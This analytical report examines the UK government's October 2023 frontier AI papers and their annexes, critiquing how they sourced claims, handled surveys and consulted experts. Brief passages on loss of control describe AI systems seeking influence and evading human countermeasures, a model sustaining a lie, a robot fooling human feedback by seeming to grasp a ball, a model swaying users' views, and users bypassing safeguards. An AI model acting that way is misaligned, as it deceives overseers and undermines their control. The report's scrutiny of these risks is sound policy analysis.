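# The UK government's 2023 papers on frontier AI capabilities and risks, and their intelligence assessment

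## What was published, by whom and why

In late October 2023 the UK government published three papers on what the most capable AI systems of the day could do, how they might develop and what harm could follow. The papers were background reading for the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting that the government hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) issued the main paper, *Frontier AI: capabilities and risks*. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers on scientific evidence, wrote the first annex, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*. The second, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, is a much shorter assessment that names no author or department and lists intelligence assessments among its sources. In April 2025 the government added a long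 report on scenarios for 2030 as Annex C.

| Paper | Issued by | Length | Subject | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main paper | DSIT | About 30 pages | Capabilities and risks of frontier AI | 2023 and the next several years |
| Annex A | GO-Science | More than 130 numbered paragraphs | Uncertainties, future risks and scenarios | 2030 |
| Annex B | UK government, no department named | Ten numbered paragraphs, plus a summary and conclusions | Safety and security risks of generative AI | 2025 |
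| Annex C (added 2025) | GO-Science | 158 pages | The scenarios in full, with evidence and public reactions | 2030 |

DSIT's main paper described the systems of 2023 and argued that rapid progress would probably continue for several years. It looked further ahead mainly when reporting surveys and forecasts of human-level AI by 2035. GO-Science looked as far as 2030 and gave policymakers five scenarios instead of a single forecast. Annex B stopped at 2025, citing the fast pace of the technology and the lack of agreement on how to measure it. It also referred to "the next 18 months", which would end in April 2025 if counted from publication, so "to 2025" probably means early 2025.

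### The summit and the AI of 2023

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit: introduction* lists five objectives for the summit. The papers served the first, which was a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and the need for action. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023* describes the discussion paper as an "initial step" towards this objective.

About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended the summit. On the first day, according to a press release from the UK government (2023), 28 countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement on the opportunities and risks of frontier AI. A minister in the UK government, which hosted the summit, said in a statement to Parliament that the discussion paper and demonstrations by the government's Frontier AI Taskforce had informed attendees about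 the key risks. Attendees had six days between the launch and the opening session to read the papers, unless the government had shown them drafts.

The papers mostly discuss large language models (LLMs). Developers build an LLM in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, which gives it most of its abilities. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on smaller, selected data, either to specialise it or to bring its behaviour closer to what the developer and users want. When the papers were published, OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude was in its second version, and Google had a chatbot called Bard.

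GPT-4 scored around the human median on calculus questions where GPT-3.5, released months earlier, had scored below most people. DSIT also said models of this class could write working code, summarise long documents and pass school and undergraduate exams, "with varying degrees of success and reliability". It noted that the models stated wrong answers with confidence, did worse when a question was worded differently from their training data, and lost track of long tasks.

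Programmers had started to turn these models into AI agents by adding software called a scaffold, which prompts the model to draw up a plan, carries out the plan step by step and gives the model tools such as a web browser. The best-known agent of 2023 was AutoGPT, which ran on GPT-4, but it was not very useful. DSIT acknowledged that agents often got stuck in loops or failed at a crucial step. In a footnote, it cited tests by ARC Evals, an evaluation group now called METR, of four agents that ran on GPT-4 and Claude. The agents were inconsistent at listing the top ten BBC news articles and failed to identify a company's recent hires.

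The summit's roundtable on loss of control reached a similar view. Its summary, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023: Roundtable Chairs' Summaries*, describes current systems as "relatively easily controlled" because they need human prompting and generally fail when asked to plan towards a goal over time. That description is now badly out of date. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) cites METR's estimates of the length of software task that leading models can finish on their own about half the time. This rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024, after the 2023 papers were published, to 12 hours by February 2026.

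### Dates and versions

The UK government's publication page dates the papers to 25 October 2023. The launch press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, is on a page with the same date, but its text announces publication "today (Thursday 26 October)", the day the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, gave a speech on AI. Presumably officials prepared the web pages the day before the launch.

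The same paper also appears under two titles. The title on the PDF cover is *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), with the subtitle "A discussion paper on the need for further research into AI risk". The web version reverses the order of the title and omits the subtitle.

The web versions of the main paper and Annex B are marked "Updated 28 April 2025". The only change listed on the publication page for that day is the addition of Annex C, so the date does not show that the 2023 text was updated. The main paper still presents AutoGPT as the leading example of an agent "as of late 2023", and its closing list of annexes still ends at B.

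GO-Science has given conflicting dates for Annex C, its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2024). The cover is dated January 2024, and GO-Science explained in the report that it had developed the scenarios quickly to feed into the summit. In the 2026 update, it dated their development to 2023 and the report's publication to April 2025. But the contents list in the update's PDF includes an annex on changes "since the April 2024 report". That looks like a mistake, since the update's text repeatedly gives 2025, as does the publication page. GO-Science most likely finished the full report in January 2024 and released it fifteen months later. It had already published five of the scenarios in Annex A in October 2023.

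### What counts as frontier AI

DSIT defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The last condition depends on the date, so GPT-4 met the definition in 2023 but would not meet it in 2026.

The words "match or" make the government's definition broader than that of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body launched by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in July 2023. The Forum defined frontier models as ones that *exceed* the most advanced existing models. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*, Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, called "frontier model" an "undefinable moving-target term" that kept existing models out of regulation. The government's definition answers half of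 this objection by including the most advanced models that existed in 2023, but what counts as a frontier model still changes as models improve.

GO-Science adopted the same definition in Annex A but used it inconsistently. In one passage it wrote that future systems would need better memory, planning, accuracy and autonomy to "fully meet the definition of Frontier AI", although a model that only matched the best models of 2023 already met it.

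The main paper leaves out narrow AI, meaning systems that do one task or a small set of tasks. DSIT gave three examples: AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go; AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures; and DALL·E 3, which makes images from text. However, DSIT discussed two protein tools, AlphaFold2 and RFDiffusion, in its pages on biological weapons, reasoning that a general model could make such tools easier to use. Its diagram of the summit's scope also includes narrow AI with dangerous capabilities.

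Annex B covers generative AI, meaning systems that create new content such as text, images, audio or video. An image generator like DALL·E 3 therefore falls outside the main paper but within Annex B, which discusses deepfakes, voice cloning and child sexual abuse images. Annex B excludes military uses. In Annex C, GO-Science remarked that a model like GPT-4 arguably fits every label then in use (large language model, generative AI, foundation model, frontier AI), so the choice of label makes no difference for GPT-4. The label does matter for claims about faked photographs or cloned voices, because a claim presented under the heading "frontier AI" may come from Annex B rather than the main paper.

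### Status, risks and conclusion

On the publication page, the government wrote that the main paper "does not represent government policy". DSIT added in the acknowledgements that the paper did not represent the views of the eight outside experts who had commented on it. GO-Science put a similar disclaimer at the head of Annex A, but the web text of Annex B has none. DSIT also conceded that it had omitted many risks, and asked readers to treat the paper as "the start of a conversation". Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, made a stronger claim in the press release, writing that the UK had become the first country "to formally summarise the risks presented by this powerful technology". A document can be a formal summary without being policy, but the disclaimers leave it unclear whose views any particular sentence represents.

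DSIT first described conditions that could make any of the risks worse. Developers had no established safety standards to follow and no reliable way to test a model for every failure, and competition gave them reasons to hurry. DSIT then grouped the risks under three headings.

*Societal harms* covers damage that can happen without ill intent. DSIT highlighted false or misleading content that reduces trust in true information, disruption to jobs, and biases that models learn from training data.

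*Misuse* covers the deliberate use of AI to do harm, through biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or disinformation. DSIT judged that the models of 2023 made only a limited difference to weapons and cyberattacks, but that better models could make a larger one.

*Loss of control* is the most speculative heading, as DSIT noted. It described two ways this might happen. People might hand over more and more decisions to AI systems because the systems are cheaper or better, until taking the decisions back becomes very hard. Or AI systems might themselves act to gain influence and reduce human control. A system would need both a disposition to do this and the ability to overcome countermeasures. DSIT saw early signs of relevant abilities, such as keeping up a lie in a simple game, but none strong enough to pose a significant risk. It called the catastrophic version "a hypothetical and hotly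 disputed risk".

The summit's official focus was narrower than the main paper's. In their introduction to the summit, officials named misuse and loss of control as its two concerns. They left misinformation, bias and mass automation to domestic policy and existing international processes, including those at the OECD and the Council of Europe. However, one of the first day's roundtables dealt with the effects of frontier AI on society, and participants disagreed about which risks should come first.

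DSIT concluded that AI risk needs more research. In the introduction, it said the government already believed this, and that the paper would explain why and focus on "evidence for risks". The paper is therefore a case for research and a poor source for a balanced assessment of how dangerous AI is. DSIT held that the risks call for further study "regardless of likelihood", so its conclusion is easy to reach and stands whether the worried or the sceptical experts turn out to be right. In the introduction, it even named a loss of trust in AI, which would deny people its benefits, as the "overarching risk".

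The specific claims behind that conclusion are harder to judge, because they rest on three kinds of evidence that outsiders can check to very different degrees. The first is published research. The main paper has more than 270 footnotes, many of which cite preprints (research papers posted publicly before peer review). Others cite system cards (developers' own reports on what their models can do and how they tested them). Readers can look up most of these sources, apart from a few works that were still forthcoming. The second is expert opinion. GO-Science consulted more than 50 experts for Annex A between April and September 2023 and reported much of what they said in phrases such as "many experts" and "some experts", so readers get a summary but not the conversations behind it. The third is intelligence judgement, in which analysts combine classified material with open sources and expert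 knowledge and state how likely they think something is. Annex B lists intelligence assessments among its sources but does not mark which of its judgements depend on them. Each paper also uses more than one kind of evidence. DSIT cited surveys of researchers, GO-Science cited preprints, and Annex B also draws on published research.

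## How the main paper used published research

DSIT wrote the main paper as a series of claims, each with a footnote and usually a hedge such as "some experts" or "it remains unclear". The paper has 279 footnotes.

A passage on sudden improvements does this well. DSIT wrote that some abilities had shown no sign of improving until models reached a certain size, and had then improved rapidly. It cited *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) for examples. It also acknowledged that researchers disagree about how to interpret these examples, and cited *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), so readers can compare the two papers and decide for themselves.

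But DSIT did not explain how it found or chose its sources, and it did not grade the studies it cited by the reliability of their methods. Researchers do both in a systematic review, a method common in medicine. They state in advance which databases they will search, which terms they will use and which studies they will accept, so that someone else can repeat the search. This matters because DSIT had said that it would focus on evidence *for* risks. Where the main paper cites no study that found a particular risk to be small, readers cannot tell whether none existed or DSIT never looked for one.

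DSIT did not grade its sources, so a paper in the journal *Nature* and a post on the blogging site Medium are both marked only by a superscript number. Readers must rely on DSIT's wording, which can mislead. For example, DSIT wrote that "studies have shown" that AI systems may explain how to acquire biological and chemical materials, but it cited only one study, a preprint.

### The mix of sources

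Roughly 100 of the 279 footnotes in the UK government's PDF link to at least one paper on a preprint server. Some of those papers had also passed peer review, because machine learning researchers often post a paper online before publishing it at a conference or in a journal. DSIT sometimes named the journal and linked to the free copy.

About 20 footnotes cite no source and only define a term or add a remark. One defines "AI risks" but gives no source for the claim it is attached to, that outside checks on models are an important way to manage those risks.

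Much of the evidence on what AI could do came from companies with a commercial interest in AI. DSIT took GPT-4's exam results from OpenAI's technical report. DSIT also said that firms had used frontier AI to automate "a wide variety of legal work", citing one paper and a law firm's announcement of its partnership with Harvey, an AI company. Its only source for the claim that AI supports "leading wealth managers" was a Morgan Stanley press release about the bank's work with OpenAI.

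DSIT also used blogs and forums, sometimes for central claims. It cited a blog post, *Language models surprised us*, and the references in it for the statement that recent progress had surprised both forecasters and machine learning experts. It referred readers to posts on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, to show how AI might gradually steer society against its own interests. The links for two books, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, lead to Wikipedia.

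Ten footnotes cite five "forthcoming" works. One was available through a link in the PDF to the file-sharing site Dropbox, but others were not available. DSIT wrote that each year better algorithms had roughly halved the computing power needed "for vision and language models". It cited published research for vision, but for language models it relied partly on an analysis that the research group Epoch had not yet released. It also claimed that AI developers would need to invest much more in security to withstand the most capable attackers. The footnote for that claim gives only two surnames, Nevo and Lahav, and the word "forthcoming".

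The paper's citations show signs of haste. A preprint on Constitutional AI, a training method developed by Anthropic, appears under three different names, "Bai et al.", "Anthropic" and "Kaplan et al.", so a reader could mistake it for three sources. DSIT also dated an article about using ChatGPT to find security flaws to 2021, the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the web version, a footnote on the trouble models have with long tasks ends at "See also:". The PDF lists two papers there, including *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan*.

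These slips do little harm on their own. How well the sources support the claims about danger matters more, and that support varies by risk.

### Biological and chemical weapons

The main paper's pages on "dual use science", meaning research that can serve good or harmful ends, have sixteen footnotes. Six cite one report, *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Five of those six cite no other source. The NTI had not released the report when the main paper was published, and the paper's web version still lists it as "forthcoming".

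DSIT relied on this one NTI report for claims that suggest different levels of risk. These were that experts disagree about the size of the risk, that models can give tailored laboratory instructions that someone might exploit, that models can plan and troubleshoot experiments, and that "significant barriers" remain for novel laboratory work. The report may well have supported all four, but in October 2023 readers could not check any of them or see whether the NTI had used experiments or interviews.

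The other nine works in these footnotes are five preprints and four journal articles. The journal articles, published in *Nature*, *Science* and *Nature Biotechnology*, are all about specialised tools for designing or studying proteins and viruses. These tools fall outside DSIT's definition of frontier AI, so none of the peer-reviewed evidence in this part of the paper concerns chatbots like GPT-4. For chatbots, DSIT relied on the NTI report and a few preprints. It cited one preprint, on a system called ChemCrow that connects a language model to chemistry software, in three footnotes.

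DSIT itself admitted the most serious gap. It wrote that it was unclear whether frontier AI added anything to existing tools such as web search, "as studies do not yet control for this". A controlled study would give one group an AI model and a comparable group only the internet, then compare how far each got. Without the second group, a finding that a chatbot can name a supplier or explain a procedure does not show that it has made an attack easier, because a search engine might have done the same. Researchers ran such controlled studies only later.

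This admission deserved more prominence. DSIT placed it in a paragraph on projected capabilities, although it applies just as much to the claims about current models a few paragraphs earlier. DSIT then concluded, without a footnote, that the impact of current systems on biological and chemical risks was "still limited". This was DSIT's own judgement, and a reasonable one given how little anyone had measured.

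### Cyberattacks

The 28 footnotes on cyber risks cite 33 different works. Sorted by kind, they look like this:

| Kind of source | Works | What DSIT mostly used them for |
|---|---|---|
| News and magazine articles | 9 | Past cyberattacks, scams, attempts to bypass safeguards |
| Security companies' blogs | 4 | Criminals' and hackers' use of AI |
| Other blog posts, tutorials and contributed columns | 4 | AI for defence, better accuracy |
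| Government bodies and regulators | 4 | Phishing, how common attacks are, harm to victims |
| Think tanks, a charity and an AI evaluation group | 4 | Automated attacks, past incidents, abuse |
| Preprints | 3 | Phishing, advice to attackers, flaws in AI systems |
| Peer-reviewed papers | 2 | Defence |
| Company announcement, leaderboard and conference talk | 3 | Future capabilities, targeted malware |

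Security companies' blogs make up only four of the 33 works, but DSIT used them for some of its most important claims. It wrote that frontier AI was "saving skilled threat actors time" in a paragraph that cites only security companies. It cited CyberArk and HYAS for the claim that AI had helped to create viruses that change over time to avoid detection. The titles of their posts, *Chatting Our Way Into Creating a Polymorphic Malware* and *BlackMamba: Using AI to Generate Polymorphic Malware*, suggest demonstrations by the companies' own staff. A demonstration shows that skilled people can do something with AI, but not that criminals were doing it or how much time it saved them.

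The third company, Check Point, had studied posts on underground hacking forums. DSIT was careful to say that users had "claimed" to use ChatGPT to recreate malware. The paper cites a fourth company, CQR, on AI systems that gather information on targets. All four companies work in security, so they gain customers when people worry about new kinds of attack. They also see more of what attackers do than most academics do, and in 2023 there was little else to cite. DSIT needed only to add a sentence telling readers that the evidence came from the security industry.

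As an example of a new attack technique, DSIT described malware that stays harmless until it recognises its intended victim. It cited a 2018 conference talk on a program called DeepLocker, given two years before GPT-3 was released. The talk shows that AI can help to hide malware, but it is not evidence about the models that the main paper was supposed to cover.

DSIT forecast that gathering information and choosing targets was "highly likely to become more effective", and cited four sources: an Anthropic announcement about longer prompts, a news story about a version of GPT-4 with a longer memory, a leaderboard for common-sense questions, and a Medium post about reducing GPT's errors. Going by their titles, none is about cyberattacks. They support the premise that models were improving, but the conclusion about attackers was DSIT's own. That conclusion was plausible, but citing four sources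 made it look better researched than it was.

Several of the news articles describe attacks on Ukraine's power grid, a train company's ticket machines and a supplier to the National Health Service. DSIT cited them to show that critical infrastructure was already a target, which was not in dispute. Both peer-reviewed papers are about defence. As with biology, DSIT gave no source for its key judgement about current models, that their help to attackers was "limited" because their output was often made up.

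In the paper's cyber pages, DSIT cites a *Harvard Business Review* article for the claim that users often get round models' safeguards. It had better evidence in the paper's earlier general discussion of safety, which cites several preprints that directly tested methods for doing so.

### Surveys of AI researchers

DSIT was much more open about its evidence when it discussed the future. It wrote that in some surveys of machine learning researchers, the median respondent saw a greater than 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2035, and added that critics had found fault with these surveys. In footnote 100, it named three surveys, gave the number of respondents and the response rate for each, and warned that respondents might differ from non-respondents in ways that nobody had measured. It also linked to a critique of the most recent survey. No other footnote in the main paper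 includes as much about the weaknesses of its sources.

However, some of the numbers are wrong or misleading. They differ from those reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

| Survey | In footnote 100 | In the survey itself |
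|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 406 respondents, 20% | 352 respondents, 21% of the 1,634 people contacted |
| Zhang and colleagues | 296 respondents, 20% | 524 responses, 20% of the 2,652 people contacted; 296 used for the forecasts |
| AI Impacts | 734 respondents, 17% | 738 responses, some partial, 17% of about 4,271 people contacted |

The figure 406 appears in the paper by Grace and colleagues, in a check that compared respondents with 399 people who had not replied, and DSIT probably took it from there. The mismatch for Zhang and colleagues matters more. They received 524 responses but excluded some, mostly from people who had skipped the forecasting questions. The 296 people behind the forecasts were about 11% of everyone contacted, so DSIT paired the smaller number of people with the higher response rate.

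DSIT also wrote that the two older surveys had looked for bias and found no significant sign of it. That is a fair summary, although Zhang and colleagues found that their respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities, and had published less or been cited less.

A bigger weakness, which DSIT did not mention, is that the answers depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. Grace and colleagues asked most participants when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. On average, they gave this a 50% chance within 45 years. The others answered a logically similar question about when machines could take over every *occupation*, and their forecast was 122 years. Zhang and colleagues found that people expected human-level AI much sooner when asked in which year it would become, say, 50% likely than when asked how likely it was by a given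 year. The difference was 57%.

The surveys also used different definitions. Grace and colleagues asked about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Zhang and colleagues asked their main sample about machines that could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. AI Impacts warned that such differences made much of Zhang and colleagues' data not directly comparable with its own surveys. DSIT put all the surveys under the heading "human-level machine intelligence".

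This research does not suggest that a 10% chance by 2035 is too high. Grace and colleagues reported an average forecast of a 10% chance within nine years of their 2016 survey. But these surveys are weak evidence for any particular date.

DSIT was less careful with the opposite view. It wrote that "many, if not most, other researchers" did not expect AI to match human performance within twenty years, but gave no figures to support "most". It cited a survey of researchers who work on language and an article by the psychologist Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic.

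### A wrong sum and a misplaced source

Footnote 89 contains the main paper's clearest arithmetic error. DSIT wanted to show that developers could not keep increasing their spending on computing power at the same rate past 2030. It started from a reported $50 million for the computing power used to train GPT-4, assumed that spending would triple each year for seven years, and arrived at $150 billion. But tripling $50 million seven times multiplies it by 2,187, which gives about $109 billion.

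Rounding might explain the difference, since growth of about 3.14 times a year would give $150 billion. But neither figure matches the main text, which refers to "hundreds of billions of pounds" for a single training run. At the exchange rate of late 2023, $150 billion was about £125 billion. Another year of tripling would bring the correct figure to $328 billion, which fits the text.

The starting figure matters more than the multiplication. In footnote 18, DSIT reported that OpenAI's chief executive put the cost of GPT-4 at more than $100 million. This may include costs other than computing power, but DSIT did not say how it relates to the starting figure. Tripling $100 million every year for seven years gives $219 billion. DSIT's conclusion that growth on this scale would need new approaches holds for all of these numbers, but the $150 billion figure is not reliable enough to quote.

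DSIT wrote that people often discover surprising capabilities in models that tests before release had missed. The example it cited in footnote 48, *The Reversal Curse: LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"*, is about a surprising failure, not a capability. DSIT evidently knew this, because twelve footnotes later it correctly cited the same paper as evidence that models sometimes fail to apply what they have learned in very basic ways.

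DSIT made the claim under the heading "Frontier AI could be more capable than evaluations indicate", but a hidden weakness suggests that AI is less capable than evaluations indicate. One could still argue that any late discovery shows how much testing misses. The claim was defensible, but the paper on emergent abilities would have been a better source for it.

### Loss of control

The UK government's pages on loss of control describe experts as divided. DSIT wrote that many experts thought loss of control very unlikely, and that some thought the whole subject a distraction from present harms. Its only source for these claims is an opinion article in *Scientific American* by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. The title fits the point about distraction, but an article by two people cannot show what "many experts" think about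 a probability.

DSIT named Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as people who think loss of control is a real possibility, and described them as the two most highly cited computer scientists of all time. It then quoted a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and noted that the signatories included the heads of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and more than 100 AI professors.

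The two footnotes cannot show whether the worried side had more support, though a reader who compares them will probably conclude that it had far more. DSIT listed famous names and a count of professors for the worried side and one article for the other, and it did not look for an equivalent list of sceptics. The statement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because its signatories did not say how likely extinction was and the sentence DSIT quoted does not mention loss of control.

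Neither footnote cites any research on how likely loss of control is. DSIT did cite research for individual steps in the argument. To show that AI systems can pursue goals their developers did not intend, it listed several papers with laboratory examples. In one, a system trained on human feedback to grasp a ball learned to hold its claw between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. To show that models might influence people, DSIT described an online study in which 1,500 participants wrote about a topic with the help of a language model that favored one side. Afterwards, they agreed with that side considerably more often.

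Such experiments can show that a step is possible, but not how likely it is that an AI system will one day combine all the steps and overcome people's attempts to stop it. DSIT had only opinions to report on that likelihood, so it was right to present the risk as disputed.

### Warnings in Annex A

GO-Science was more open than DSIT about its written sources. In paragraph 6 of Annex A, it said that many of its references were "necessarily" preprints. Its reference list also names where each work appeared, such as *Nature*, a preprint server or the newsletter site Substack. In the main paper, DSIT usually gave only a title, an author and a year, so readers have to follow the link to find out what kind of source it is.

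GO-Science also warned readers about particular pieces of evidence. One was a study that tested whether AI helped management consultants do better work. In paragraph 103, GO-Science cited it as "very early evidence" and advised caution until other researchers had replicated it. DSIT used the same study to list improving the performance of "leading consultants" among the things that frontier AI had already done. It added no caution, although it also cited an article on the subject called *How People Can Create – And Destroy – Value with Generative AI*.

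In the same paragraph, GO-Science wrote that the most extensive tests of models tend to come from their developers, with limited peer review. It added that a model may score well because its training data included the test questions. This applies directly to the exam results that DSIT took from OpenAI. DSIT had its own doubts and described safety testing as "ad-hoc", but it did not connect them to the test results it used.

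GO-Science was equally careful about AutoGPT. In paragraph 127, it reported a claim that AutoGPT had built an app by itself, but said the claim came from "an unverified blog". It then cited users who had seen the program get stuck in a loop.

Annex A has weaknesses too. GO-Science described its method only as "desktop research" alongside its work with experts, and gave no search terms or rules for choosing sources. The annex's list of past surveys includes the same 2019 survey twice. But the annex's warnings show that such labels were possible under the same deadline.

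### What readers could check

There is a good case for a quick review like DSIT's. GPT-4 was seven months old, and peer review often takes longer. If DSIT had accepted only peer-reviewed work, its pages on biological weapons would have covered protein tools and those on cyberattacks would have covered defence. It would have told the summit almost nothing about how people might misuse a chatbot. Preprints let it include work only weeks old. They are also free to read, and most describe their methods, so a reader with the right training can judge them.

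This argument does not apply to every source in the footnotes. None of them has passed peer review, but a preprint that fully describes its experiment is easier to assess than a press release or a security company's blog. Labels are also more useful in a paper written quickly, because readers cannot assume that someone has already removed the weak sources.

In October 2023, a reader could have redone the sum in footnote 89, compared the survey figures with the originals and noticed that *The Reversal Curse* was about a failure, all in an afternoon. Working through the preprints on safeguards and unintended goals would have taken more time and some expertise. DSIT gave enough information for others to find its mistakes in these parts of its argument.

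Readers had to take other claims on trust. The NTI report, Epoch's analysis of language models and the work by Nevo and Lahav were unavailable. Only OpenAI had the information needed to confirm what GPT-4 had cost or to check whether its training data included the exam questions. CyberArk and HYAS described their malware, but readers could not find out whether criminals were using anything like it.

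Readers also cannot see how outside experts influenced the text, because DSIT did not publish its eight reviewers' comments or say which comments it had accepted. At least four of the reviewers (Bengio, Sara Hooker, Arvind Narayanan and Irene Solaiman) also wrote works cited in the footnotes. That is normal in a small field, and these four hold quite different views about AI risk. But readers cannot tell whether any of them objected to the use of a source, including their own work.

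## How expert opinion was gathered and turned into scenarios

Eight experts commented on the main paper, which DSIT had written. For Annex A, GO-Science consulted more than 50 experts over about six months and used their opinions as evidence. John McDermid, a professor of safety at the University of York, is the only person named in both groups.

### The main paper's eight reviewers

The UK government promoted the panel on its publication page, calling the reviewers "leading minds" and introducing Yoshua Bengio as a winner of the Turing Prize, the best-known award in computing. In the acknowledgements of the government's main paper, however, DSIT wrote that the eight reviewers "only provided comments for consideration".

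DSIT chose people who disagreed. Bengio and Paul Christiano, founder of the US non-profit Alignment Research Center, took the risk of losing control of AI very seriously. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, was a well-known critic of exaggerated claims about AI. Alexander Babuta worked on security at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI. Three others worked for AI companies: Sara Hooker at Cohere, William Isaac at Google DeepMind and Irene Solaiman at Hugging Face. DSIT printed the names without employers.

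This kind of review is much weaker than peer review at a journal, where an editor who did not write the paper picks the reviewers, usually specialists in its subject. The authors must answer each serious objection, and the editor can demand changes or reject the paper. DSIT was author, editor and publisher. It picked the reviewers, decided which comments to act on, and had to publish before the summit whatever the reviewers thought. Many journals also keep their reviews private, but the editor sees whether the authors have dealt with the objections, while nobody outside the government could check that DSIT had.

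The panel of eight was also small for a paper that covers topics from protein design to the job market. None of its members is known for work on biological or chemical weapons, and DSIT relied heavily on one unpublished report for that subject. After the review, the paper still had an arithmetic error in footnote 89 and wrong survey figures in footnote 100. Perhaps no reviewer checked these footnotes, or perhaps DSIT ignored a correction.

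The footnotes cite work by four of the reviewers. A fifth, Christiano, co-authored the 2017 research behind DSIT's example of the claw that only appeared to grasp a ball. So most of the panel had helped to produce the evidence they were reviewing. This is less of a problem at a journal, where an editor can discount a reviewer who defends their own work.

### Who GO-Science consulted

In Annex A, GO-Science thanked people for giving advice, taking part in workshops and commenting on drafts, often to deadlines it admitted were "unreasonable". It listed 50 of them by name and job.

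| Where they worked | People | Who they included |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 7 | Demis Hassabis, its chief executive, and Shane Legg, its chief AGI scientist |
| Other technology companies | 8 | Two people from Microsoft and one each from Anthropic, Cohere, Conjecture, IBM, OpenAI and Stability AI |
| Universities, university hospitals and the Alan Turing Institute | 28 | Geoffrey Hinton, Shannon Vallor, Michael Wooldridge |
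| Government, public agencies, the OECD and non-profits | 7 | The government's chief scientific adviser for national security |

Three of the 15 people in the company rows also held university posts. Almost half of the 15 came from Google DeepMind, perhaps because it is based in London. One came from OpenAI, which had made the best-known model at the time, and that person worked in global affairs rather than research. Nobody came from Meta, although GO-Science singled it out as the company with the resources to keep releasing powerful open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt.

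AI research, robotics, the safety of autonomous systems, ethics, public policy and medicine are all well represented on the list of contributors, with three people in medicine from Birmingham's university and hospitals alone. The list has only one professor of economics, Anton Korinek, and one professor of law, Marion Oswald. No job title mentions cyber security, biological weapons, elections or international relations, and nobody comes from a trade union, a consumer group or an institution in China. Job titles are an imperfect guide to expertise, since two contributors worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which also studies biological threats. But one economist and no named specialist in international relations seems too few, given that GO-Science went on to write a scenario about mass job losses and to make geopolitics one of its five main uncertainties.

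Officials may have filled some of these gaps. GO-Science listed 18 government bodies, including the Treasury, the Home Office, the Ministry of Defence, GCHQ (the UK's signals intelligence agency) and its cyber security arm, the NCSC, but did not name the officials or say how many took part. GO-Science described its sources as expert engagement and desk research, so the officials' involvement does not make Annex A an intelligence assessment. The Alan Turing Institute, the Royal Society, the British Academy and the Royal Academy of Engineering also contributed.

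GO-Science did not record what each person did, so a professor who attended every workshop would be listed in the same way as an executive who answered one email. As in the main paper, some of the people consulted were also sources. The reference list in Annex A includes works with Stefano Albrecht, Lewis Ho, Ardi Janjeva and Oswald as first author.

The lack of detail makes it hard to judge how much support there was for the opinions GO-Science reported. For example, it said "the balance of opinion" was that open-source models would not catch up with those of the leading companies. Readers can assess the practical reasons it gave, chiefly the cost of computing power, but they cannot tell whether 26 people out of 50 held this view or nine of the ten who discussed it. They also cannot tell who held it, which matters because several contributors worked for companies that sold access to closed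 models, and Stability AI was the only company on the list known mainly for releasing models openly.

One more formal way to collect expert opinion is a Delphi exercise, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. This produces numbers and stops the most senior person from swaying the others. GO-Science did not report doing anything like it for Annex A. Conversations and workshops have an advantage when a subject is new, because experts can raise problems that nobody thought to put in a questionnaire. They are much less useful for measuring how many people hold a view.

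### Dates for AGI

GO-Science did give numbers for one question, when artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive. It defined AGI as a machine able to match or exceed human performance at most cognitive tasks. The experts' estimates for an "initial AGI" ranged "from 2025 to 2070 to never". Several people at leading AI companies thought some form of AGI was possible within five to ten years, while other experts thought it was impossible.

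In a note, GO-Science wrote that this was not a large survey and that it did not claim a representative sample. It still thought the range showed how uncertain experts were. It does, but a range shows only the most extreme answers. One person could have said 2025, another 2070 and a third never, with everyone else between 2035 and 2040, or the answers could have been spread evenly. Consulting more people could have widened the range but not narrowed it.

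The dates may not all refer to the same thing. GO-Science acknowledged that experts defined AGI differently, so an expert who expected a fairly modest system in 2025 may not have disagreed with one who expected a far more capable system in 2070. It also did not explain whether the experts had named the most likely year, the year by which AGI became as likely as not, or the earliest possible year. GO-Science was clearer about the surveys it cited beside the range, writing that in surveys held between 2011 and 2022, estimates of when human-level AI would become 50% likely fell between 2040 and 2068.

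GO-Science's account of why the experts disagreed is more useful than a date because it includes developments that a government can watch for. Some experts thought that more computing power, data and money would be enough for the existing kind of model to keep gaining new abilities. Others thought this approach would reach its limits, after which progress would depend on new designs, better algorithms and better hardware. Some held views in between. GO-Science then listed four things that could make the existing approach falter: a shortage of computing power, an end to the predictable gains from larger models, a shortage of good training data, and slow adoption.

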